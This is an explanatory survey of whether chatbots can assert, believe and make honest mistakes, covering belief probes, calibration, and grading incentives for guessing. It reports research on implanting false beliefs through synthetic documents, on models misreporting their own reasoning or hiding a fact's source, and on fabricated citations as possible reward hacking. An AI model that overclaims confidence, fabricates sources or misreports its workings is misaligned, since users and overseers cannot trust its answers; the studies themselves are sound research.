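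In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a system to estimate how probable statements are, given a fixed body of data, without rewarding it for pleasing a judge. Most of the data would record that someone *claimed* something, and the system would treat the truth of the claim as a hidden variable that might explain why the person made it. They call the system honest if its estimates are calibrated and it doesn't choose them for their effects, and they explicitly allow that an honest system may still be mistaken.

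Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems of this kind. The theorem about judges does not obviously apply, since no judge would mark the answers, but a similar ambiguity could arise if "this is true" and "people would say this" fitted the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues expect the truth of claims to be the better explanation, because a single fact can account for what many sources say, but they treat this as an assumption that experiments will have to test. They also concede that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved", because the system might represent things internally that it can't express in words.

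## Whether a language model can believe or assert what it says

Suppose the railway replaces the clerk with a chatbot. A traveller asks about the 10.15, and the screen shows "It leaves from platform 4." Like the clerk, the chatbot has the current timetable but no news of the move to platform 7. The clerk's answer was an honest mistake because she believed and asserted it, but it isn't obvious that the chatbot did either.

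A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. They then usually fine-tune it, for example by asking people to rate its answers and rewarding the kind those people prefer. Friedl and colleagues treated a system's model of the world as its beliefs, but this doesn't show that any existing chatbot has beliefs.

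### Reasons to think that chatbots assert things

*Chatting with Bots* (Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, people keep using chatbots because the output is informative often enough, much as they keep asking a clerk who usually knows the answer. Second, some outputs seem to present things as facts, while others don't. People complain that a chatbot has "hallucinated" if it invents a court case in answer to a legal question, but not if it invents one for a short story. Third, a chatbot will often defend, explain or retract an answer, which a talking clock can't do.

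In 1973, Bernard Williams doubted that machines assert anything in the full sense. He connected assertion with "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". Williams and Bayne illustrate the worry with ants that happen to spell a true sentence in the sand. The ants assert nothing, because they don't intend to say anything. Paul Grice required more elaborate intentions. On his account, a speaker intends her hearer to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because he has recognised it.

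Williams and Bayne reply that a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today probably can't meet Grice's conditions, yet seems to be doing something close to asserting. As for simpler intentions, they cite a 2023 study by Todd and colleagues, who found internal states in language models that encode a task, such as translating English into Spanish. The researchers could start or interrupt the task by changing these states. A washing machine's dial can also start or interrupt a task, so this kind of control is at most part of what an intention does.

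Other philosophers think that intentions don't matter much here. Freiman and Miller (2020) asked why an airport loudspeaker announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn the gate in the same way. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) accepts that pointing to missing intentions does not answer this question. Someone could call the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion" and say it passes on knowledge just as well.

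Almotahari thinks current language models can't assert anything because they don't show us "discursive respect." A cooperative speaker shows this respect when she is disposed to consider what her hearer wants to find out and to get it right for him. We owe the same respect to anyone who shows it to us. We don't owe it to current language models, so they can't be showing it to us. They therefore lack the ability to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do, which assertion requires. They may be more like reliable clocks, from which we can learn the time although clocks don't assert it.

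The argument requires only that the clerk be *able* to cooperate, so it isn't refuted by a bored clerk who makes an assertion just to get the traveller to go away. The step about what we owe to models is weaker. Someone who thinks that models do take account of their hearers could conclude that we owe models something. Chatbots do appear to take account of their hearers. If the traveller adds that he uses a wheelchair, the answer may mention the lift. The dispute is over whether this is respect or only looks like it, and it's hard to see how facts about our own obligations could settle that.

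### Speaking on behalf of a company

Perhaps a railway's chatbot makes no assertions of its own, and the railway makes them through it. Nickel, who proposed this view in 2013, compared such machines to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. When she asks for the flour, she is conveying her father's request. On this view, a chatbot needs no beliefs or intentions, because the people behind it have them.

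These people are hard to identify. The developers of a general-purpose chatbot have never considered most of the questions it answers, so they can hardly be asserting the answers. The view is more plausible when an organisation takes responsibility for everything the system outputs, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department that issues traffic fines through an AI system. The ticket window is probably such a case.

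The proxy view faces a dilemma that Butlin and Viebahn raise and Williams and Bayne endorse. Some proxies only read out a script. Others decide for themselves how to represent their principal's views, and so make their own assertions about what the principal thinks. A chatbot does much more than read a script, but if it is the second kind of proxy, it needs the abilities required to make assertions, which the proxy view was supposed to make unnecessary.

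The view also makes sincerity harder to assess. If the railway asserted "platform 4", it was sincere only if it believed that, and the railway employs the controller, who knew that the train was leaving from platform 7. Nobody would call the answer a lie, but "honest mistake" isn't quite right either. Under the proxy view, the traveller may know whom to hold responsible for the answer without knowing whether anyone believed it.

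### Accountability and playing a part in the practice

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for a system to be able to make assertions. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first. Fine-tuning for correctness may fix that, but they argue that the model will still fail the second.

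According to Williams and Bayne's summary, sanctioning a speaker involves three things: hearers keep track of her credibility, she is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for her. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on people's ratings may make it sensitive to their assessments. But losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot, because it has no interests. Butlin and Viebahn compare the chatbot with a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report a wrong reading. The thermometer responds to criticism, but it seems implausible that anyone can sanction it or that it asserts the temperature.

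The thermometer example is less decisive than it looks, because a thermometer also can't explain a reading, defend it or take it back, and any of these could be why it doesn't assert. It isn't clear why losing credibility must hurt a speaker if it already changes what she does.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that chatbots already occupy the role of a speaker. He imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, telling its user that a film starts at 8 pm when it doesn't. An assertion commits a speaker to a particular hearer, so somebody owes this user an apology or an excuse. Löhr argues that this can't be someone for whom Alexa speaks as a proxy, and that the conversation makes no sense unless we treat the commitment as Alexa's. He concludes that either chatbots don't really speak, and we have no words for what they do, or we should broaden our notion of responsibility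 to include them. He prefers the second option.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) points to a gap in this account. People in a conversation keep a kind of score of who has said what and what each is committed to. A chatbot's outputs enter that score as things for people to assess, but the chatbot doesn't keep score itself, so it can't have normative standing. If Löhr's Alexa responds to the complaint with "I apologize!", it isn't clear that the user has received an apology. A paper on such apologies, *beyond bullshit*, denies that chatbots are the kind of linguistic or moral agents that can make them.

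Williams and Bayne think that chatbots fall between asserters and non-asserters. They call them *proto-asserters* because they have only some of the features of an asserter, or have them only partly, as toddlers do in a different way. Green and Michel object that an utterance can't be a speech act to some degree. But it would be surprising if children went from not asserting to asserting between one sentence and the next. Williams and Bayne's proposal seems sensible, although it doesn't help settle a dispute that needs a yes or no, such as one over who must pay for the missed train.

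### Testing models on Moore's paradox

If asserters must understand the rules of assertion, then whether models can assert depends partly on how well they understand those rules. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". This is a version of Moore's puzzle about dogs that bark, with belief in place of knowledge. Like people, most of the models judged that such sentences make less sense than ordinary ones but more sense than contradictions.

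The models' judgments also depended on whether the speaker was asserting a sentence or reading it aloud. In one version, a pupil reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and then adds that she doesn't believe it. Her remark makes sense because she hasn't asserted that the gate is closed. Having her read the sentence aloud rather than assert it raised the models' acceptance by 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. The same change raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

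Zheng and colleagues then asked the models to choose what to say in various situations. When a speaker's evidence favoured a statement but she believed the opposite, the models chose to state her belief rather than what the evidence supported, unlike Stella, the creationist who taught evolution. But when the researchers asked who might say "p, but I don't believe that p", the models included this speaker, although they had never chosen those words for her. Reasoning made such mismatches more frequent, and some models named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. The models can state the rule but don't apply it consistently, whereas many people follow the rules of assertion without being able to state them.

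### What it would take to have beliefs

A chatbot's answer can be sincere only if the chatbot has a belief that matches it. On *dispositional* accounts, believing that the train leaves from platform 4 means being ready to say so, walk there, plan around it and be surprised if the platform is empty. A chatbot has some of these dispositions. It will repeat the answer, work out the quickest route to platform 4 and correct a traveller who says 5, but nobody has good reason to think that it would feel surprise. On Schwitzgebel's view, the chatbot could be an in-between case of belief, like the manager who marks down women's applications.

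On *representational* accounts, a belief is an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and guides what the believer does. Researchers look for such states by training simple classifiers, called *probes*, on a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. Williams and Bayne describe work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found activation patterns in two of Meta's LLaMA models that differ between true and false statements. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false.

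A pattern inside a language model that separates true statements from false ones may not be a belief, because it might instead track whether a sentence sounds like something from an encyclopedia. In 2024 Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four criteria for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief to be called one.

| Criterion | What it requires | How a state could fail |
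|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | On subjects where the model should know the answers, the state mostly marks true statements as true. | It marks "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru" alike. |
| Coherence | The state respects logical connections between statements. | It marks both "The train is on time" and "The train is not on time" as true. |
| Uniformity | The same kind of state works across subjects. | It separates true from false in geography but not in chemistry. |
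| Use | The state affects what the model does. | Changing it leaves every answer the same. |

As Williams and Bayne note, Herrmann and Levinstein treat these criteria as matters of degree. Marks and Tegmark's results mainly concern accuracy and use. They are some evidence that certain models have belief-like states, but not evidence that a ticket-window chatbot has one about the 10.15 train.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) asks whether a model's activations represent grapefruits and governments or only words and grammar. On one influential approach, the answer depends on how the activations got their function. Developers first train models to predict words, which suggests that the activations are about words, but fine-tuning for correctness might give them a function concerning the world. If the chatbot represents only which words are likely to come next,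 "platform 4" may be an excellent prediction of text, and the controller's decision doesn't make it a mistake about trains.

### Whether a believer could be wrong about everything

If a state has to be fairly accurate before it counts as a belief, no system could be sincere and wrong about everything. The philosopher Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion about people. He argued that we can work out what someone believes only by connecting her words with her surroundings, and that this requires us to assume she is mostly right. Suppose a woman says that platforms are wet, fish live in them and boats sail along them. It would be more sensible to conclude that she means rivers by "platforms" than that she has many false beliefs about platforms.

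The same reasoning applies to a model whose developers reversed every statement in its training text, so that "is" became "is not" and "is not" became "is". Its output would all look false, but an interpreter could make nearly all of it true by reading "is not" as "is". Davidson would say that the model means "is" when it writes "is not".

A critic can reply that this shows only what an interpreter must assume. If a powerful demon deceived someone about everything, she could still have beliefs, even though we might be unable to work out what they were. The critic will deny Davidson's view that there is no more to what a person believes than an interpreter who knew all the relevant facts could find out. Researchers who use the accuracy criterion don't have to take sides, because if none of a model's internal states matched the truth on any subject, they couldn't tell which states were its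 beliefs, and so couldn't tell whether its errors were honest.

Neither argument establishes how much accuracy is enough. A model could be honestly wrong about every platform at one station, or about most of medieval medicine, as long as it was right about enough of the surrounding facts for its beliefs to be about platforms or medicine.

### The charge of bullshit

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater rejected the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements because it suggests that the system normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. They argued that a language model produces text that looks right by the same process whether or not the text is true, so it is indifferent to truth in the way Harry Frankfurt thought bullshitters are. They called bullshit *soft* if the speaker merely doesn't care about the truth, and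 *hard* if the speaker also tries to mislead people about what they are doing. They thought ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and that whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether it has something like intentions.

If they are right, a chatbot's false answers are neither honest mistakes nor lies.

One objection is that prediction is only the first stage of training. If developers then reward correct answers, the truth does affect which answers the model learns to give. *The Polite Liar* (2025) replies that training on people's ratings rewards politeness, not truth. Its example is a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to anyone's calendar, because users want an answer. This reply is strong where raters can't check the facts, but much weaker where they can, or where developers check answers automatically, as they can with arithmetic.

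Marks and Tegmark's experiments suggest another objection, since a system whose answers depend on an internal marker of truth doesn't seem indifferent to truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could answer that someone can know the truth and still not care about it, like an orator who has studied the Founding Fathers but says whatever pleases the crowd. Showing that a model isn't indifferent would therefore also require measuring how often its representation of the truth decides the answer when a false answer would please the user more.

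"Indifferent" is also an awkward word for something that may not care about anything. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, but nobody calls its readings bullshit, because its makers built it to track the temperature. The charge of bullshit seems most convincing when a system's developers rewarded plausible answers without checking them, and in that case it is partly a criticism of the developers.

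### Implanting a false belief

A probe meant to detect truth is a poor tool for finding honest mistakes, because when it marks a false statement as true, either the model or the probe may be wrong. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the false belief themselves and trying to give it to a model.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They compared three methods. The first was to state the fact persuasively in the model's instructions, and the second was to edit the part of the network that seemed to store the true fact. The third, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, was to train the model on articles, textbook pages and similar texts that a language model had written as if the false fact were true. The researchers used 40,000 of these documents for each fact, mixed with 40,000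 ordinary web pages.

One of the false facts was that cakes bake best at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. The researchers tested whether the model would use the fact when they hadn't mentioned it, for example when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Direct editing worked badly, while the instructions and the synthetic documents usually worked, except with blatant falsehoods in the practical tasks.

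The two successful methods gave different results when the researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". Models that had read the fact in their instructions gave it up much more often, as if they had been playing along, while models trained on the documents hardly changed their answers. In four-turn debates against another model, the document-trained models kept most of the false claims and often tried to persuade their opponent. In tests on a different model, Qwen3-32B, allowing up to 1,200 tokens (pieces of text) of thinking made no consistent difference either.

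Slocum and colleagues also looked inside. An ordinary truth probe classed most of the implanted facts as true, including those from instructions, which the models had readily abandoned. So passing this probe isn't good evidence of a settled belief. For a harder test, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, added 20 subjects that they had left alone, and trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to see whether it could judge the last. These were the results for the false facts from synthetic documents:

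| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the harder probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. | no, in every case |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. | no, in three of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. | yes |
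| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | yes |

Slocum and colleagues point out that detection doesn't prove disbelief. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have picked up traces of that. But the blatant falsehoods were fragile in other ways. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Its acceptance of the law looks less like a belief than like the manager's opinion of women engineers, which also depended on how the question came up.

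The cake model is the closest anyone has come to deliberately building an honest mistake. If it believes what it outputs, "bake it at 450" is sincere and incorrect. The answer may even be supported, since thousands of documents give the same temperature, just as the clerk would have had good evidence if a forger had replaced her timetable. But the model's original training data probably contained plenty of recipes that give 350 °F, and someone who had read both would need a reason to trust the newer ones.

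Fine-tuning a separate model for every false fact takes a lot of work. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to believe any fact they put between special markers in its instructions. They trained it on documents about false facts, each with its own fact between the markers, and tested it on facts it had never seen. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and didn't mention the instructions as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

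The model with this training gave in more easily when a user pushed back than models that had each trained on a single fact. But when Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as the "Ondari River", their model kept most of its ability to tell the difference, while the single-fact models largely lost it. Learning one falsehood from thousands of realistic documents had apparently made those models worse at telling fact from fiction in general. This suggests that a false belief is hard to add without disturbing true ones, though it isn't the collapse of belief that Davidson's argument concerns.

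A sceptic can still say that all these models are playing a part, only more stubbornly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that fine-tuning doesn't remove the original problem. To check whether a belief was implanted, researchers must use the same methods they would use to find out what any model believes, and the model may still be role-playing. But even a human who keeps up a part in unrelated tasks, under direct challenge and after being told to stop is hard to distinguish from a believer.

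### What models report about themselves

A chatbot may also output "I'm fairly sure it's platform 4" or "I checked the timetable first". Such sentences are common in human writing, so a model could produce them without having the confidence or doing the checking they describe. They are sincere only if they match what the model takes to be true of itself.

Reports of belief are the easiest for a model to get right. It can produce them as Gareth Evans described people doing, by considering trains rather than itself, so "I believe it's platform 4" may match its answer about the platform without any introspection. Reports of how it reached the answer are harder. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers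 asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made the same kind of error when explaining their choice of stockings. If the model has any view of its own workings, its answer may well have been an honest mistake.

Training can also distort what a model reports. Sutradhar and Roger's model sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported its answer, which was true. They then trained it further, rewarding it for using the fact without naming the source. It did so more often afterwards, but they warn that a high belief rate is then weaker evidence of belief, because they had trained against their own measure. The model may believe the fact, or it may just have stopped disclosing that the fact came from its instructions.

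Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, looked for reports that depend on a model's inner states in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. It almost never claimed to notice one when he had added nothing, so the correct reports were probably not guesses. But a 20% success rate still makes the model an unreliable source on its own inner states.

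In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's previous answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to its activations from before that answer, it more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. The model seems to have checked a record of its earlier states, which Lindsey had altered. Its claim to have meant the word was false, but reasonable given that record.

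## What a language model's probabilities express

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, and a weather forecaster who says "70%" is sincere if that number matches her credence. A language model can also output "70%", and it computes a probability for every piece of text it might produce. Those are probabilities of wordings rather than credences, so seeing them is not enough to check whether the model's stated confidence is sincere.

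### One city, several wordings

A model produces text one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the model gives "New" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "York" a probability of 0.8, the answer "New York" has a probability of 0.4. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens.

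Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it assigns these probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.45 |
| It's Canberra | 0.25 |
| The city of Canberra | 0.10 |
| Sydney | 0.20 |

Three of the answers name Canberra, so the proposition that Canberra is the capital gets 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.80. Someone who looked only at the most likely wording would think the model was 45% confident. The most likely wording can even be wrong. If the model spread the 0.80 evenly over five ways of naming Canberra, each would get 0.16, less than the 0.20 for "Sydney". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes this problem in multiple-choice tests, where "PC" may take probability away from the listed answer "computer".

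An answer can be worded in too many ways to list them all, so researchers sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and add up the probabilities within each group.

### What a text would say

Even the sum may be only a forecast of the text, not a credence about Australia or anything else outside it. Suppose a model is continuing a chain email of "amazing facts" that has already claimed that people use only 10% of their brains and that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The next line begins "A goldfish has a memory of". Another popular myth is likely to follow, so a model that predicts the email well might give a total probability of 0.9 to the various wordings of "three seconds". A person who knew this kind of email could make the same forecast while being sure that goldfish remember things for months.

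The probability a model gives an answer is closer to the probability that the answer is correct when the text is of a kind whose writers usually get things right. This may be why *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found good calibration in base models, which are trained only to predict text. The study tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, counting answers with the same meaning as the same answer. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they gave a short answer or a sentence, but not when they reasoned at length first. Models with further training were not reliably well calibrated in any style of answer.

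Further training can change what the probabilities describe. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.80. If developers reward correct answers, the model will get the most reward by naming Canberra every time, so training will push the probability towards 1 even though the model has learned nothing new about Australia. The probability then reflects a policy for answering more than a forecast.

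### Three candidates for a credence

Researchers have used three numbers as a model's confidence in an answer:

- *Summed token probability* is the total for all the wordings of the answer, 0.80 in the example.
- *Sample frequency* is how often the model gives the answer when someone asks the same question many times.
- *Stated confidence* is the percentage that the model outputs in words.

If a model answers immediately and chooses each token according to its probabilities, sample frequency estimates the summed probability. If the summed probability for Canberra is 0.8, about 800 of 1,000 answers will name it. The two can differ when the model reasons first. Seven of ten chains of reasoning might end in Canberra and three in Sydney. Because each chain has already settled its answer by the last step, the token probability of that answer would be about 0.99, while Canberra's sample frequency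 would be 0.7.

A model's stated confidence can differ from both, because the model generates it like any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from human writing how people express confidence, but not how reliable those expressions are. A stated percentage can still be informative, since people's expressions of confidence are related to their knowledge, but it may not reflect anything inside the model.

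Suppose a model's summed probability for Canberra is 0.80, it names Canberra in 95 of 100 samples after reasoning, and it states "99%". A sincere percentage should match the model's credence, but stated confidence can't be the measure of that credence, because any percentage it stated would then count as sincere. Sample frequency is a better measure, and it is close to what *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) means by "faithful" uncertainty, in which a model's words reflect how likely it is to give conflicting answers. But sample frequency can overstate confidence in a best guess. A person asked a hundred times which horse will win might name Ajax every time and still give him only a 40% chance.

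A credence also has to affect decisions, such as whether to answer when a mistake would be serious. So it seems best to treat the summed probability and the sample frequency as evidence about a model's credence, and to check whether the model acts on any candidate credence. Models may not have credences at all. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that they do but consider the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models have credences, the usual tests may not track them.

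Some developers aim for calibration instead. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains a model to state the chance that its answer is correct, so a model that is right two times in three should output "67%". If a model gives the same answer in 80% of samples but is right only 60% of the time on such questions, "80%" would be faithful, but the calibrated figure would be "60%". A person who discovered this about herself would lower her credence to 0.6, and "60%" would then be both faithful and calibrated. A model could instead learn to output "60%" on such questions while otherwise acting exactly as before, which would improve its calibration without making it sincere.

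### How well the numbers agree

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and co-authors asked models to judge whether a proposed answer was true. In 2023, Tian and co-authors found that for models trained on human preferences, stated confidence could be better calibrated than token probabilities. Later studies disagreed about which was better calibrated.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found one reason for the disagreement. They asked five open models questions from four datasets, and had each model state its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. They then kept those answers and stated probabilities fixed while measuring the token probability of each answer in several contexts. The table gives results for two of these contexts, averaged over the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across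 groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Confidence score | Calibration error | Chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than token probability in one context and worse in the other. Token probability has nearly the same calibration error in both contexts, but for opposite reasons. It averaged only 0.149 after the bare question, which was usually too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, which was too high in all 20 combinations. A person's credence about a capital city shouldn't depend so much on how the question is phrased. However, Kim and Kang scored only one wording of each answer instead of adding up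 the probabilities of different wordings. A bare question may make a full-sentence reply more likely, which would lower the probability of a short answer without lowering the model's confidence in the city.

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the wording problem in eight of their ten tasks by giving models a fixed list of options. They asked 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, and compared the rating with the probability of the chosen option. The ratings were a poor guide to which answers had a high internal probability. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

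Models with further training to follow instructions had a slightly higher correlation than base models (0.172 against 0.118), though the difference could be chance. Their stated confidence was clearly worse calibrated, with an error of 0.287 against 0.191. Part of the problem is that their scores cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to distinguish one question from another. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an extreme case in which small models stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. It also cites Miao and Ungar's finding that models encode how likely they are to be right separately from the confidence they will state. If so, a model's internal state can indicate that an answer is likely to be wrong even when the model states high confidence in it.

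A low correlation doesn't prove insincerity, because the probability of an option is only a proxy for a credence. Most of these results come from fairly small open models, whose internal probabilities researchers can read. Training can improve calibration. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one fine-tuning method cut the calibration error of stated confidence, averaged over several samples, from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones.

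### Why a model guesses

Researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to introduce a two-part explanation of "hallucinations", or plausible falsehoods.

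A model learning to predict text can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but a birthday doesn't follow from anything else. If the model has no information about someone's birthday, the best it can do is spread its probability over the calendar. Those probabilities may be perfectly calibrated, but a date picked from them will almost always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the data is correct.

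A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but most tests discourage this by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, even when the model has only 1% confidence in its best guess. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If one abstains on the remaining 40, it scores 60. If the other guesses and gets a quarter of them right, it scores 70 but makes 30 errors. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they will tend to choose models that guess.

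The remedy is an old one from school examinations. A test can take away points for errors, and state the penalty in the question. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t):

1. With confidence p, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).
2. This is above 0, the score for abstaining, if p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t.
3. Adding pt to both sides leaves p > t.

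| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 60% sure should abstain and one that is 80% sure should answer. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for this threshold as 2.) Whether the model answers or abstains shows whether its confidence is above t, and repeating the question with different thresholds narrows the confidence down. Unlike a Brier score, this test doesn't require the model to state a percentage.

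Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors: a model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this lowered every model's score, and GPT-5 fell from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer who looked only at those scores would have rejected the method, even though it prevented many false answers. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the same method raised every score, and GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

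### Objections to the grading account

Telling a model the penalty may not be enough to change what it does. The four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but without the double check they all had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as penalties rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), one study found that an instruction to abstain changed models' behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. Another found that models stayed insensitive to the threshold even after reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt.

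These results weaken the case for the remedy more than the case for the diagnosis, since developers may have rewarded guessing for so long that a sentence in the prompt can't undo it. The failure of reinforcement learning is harder to explain, although *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also reports that models each trained for a single fixed penalty did well at high penalties. Models may learn to be cautious more easily than they learn to adjust their caution. The results also count against treating stated confidence as a credence. In a test called RiskEval, researchers could improve models' scores by applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards, which means the percentages contained useful information that the models had not used in deciding whether to answer.

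No one has shown how much of the problem grading causes, either. OpenAI says in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that hallucinations persist only "partly" because of grading. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested the related idea that developers reward answers that look well sourced without checking the sources. He put 900 questions to 12 versions of open models, from base models to fully trained ones. Invented citations rose from 4.8% before further training to 56.7% afterward. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the trained versions but not in the base models.

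That pattern fits an explanation based on rewards, but Naboulsi had also predicted that training would increase fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and it didn't. Models that had simply learned to follow instructions might also invent citations when asked for them. His verdict is "possibly, but not proven", because only an experiment that changed the reward during training could settle the question.

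A practical objection is that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. A traveller asking about a train won't say how sure the chatbot should be before answering, whereas a good clerk works out without being told that a missed connection matters. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also concede that classifying responses as right, wrong or abstentions leaves out useful replies such as "I would guess".

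### Honest mistake or overclaim

A student who guesses in an exam isn't being dishonest, because everyone knows the rules and nobody takes her answer as a claim to know. The clerk who says "4, at a guess" is honest for the same reason. But a model trained on exams can mislead a user if it answers "His birthday is 3 July" without saying that this is a guess, and the user takes it as an assertion.

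If the model has credences at all, that answer isn't an honest mistake. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that no stable belief is behind them, and three different birthdays in three attempts are a clear case. The model is overclaiming, like the clerk who confidently announces platform 4 without any idea which platform is right. It may be doing something worse if its probabilities are spread evenly over the year and count as credences, because it then gives 3 July a chance of 1 in 365 and states something it takes to be almost certainly false. On the subjectivist definition, that would be a lie if it were an assertion, though there is no sign of any wish to deceive.

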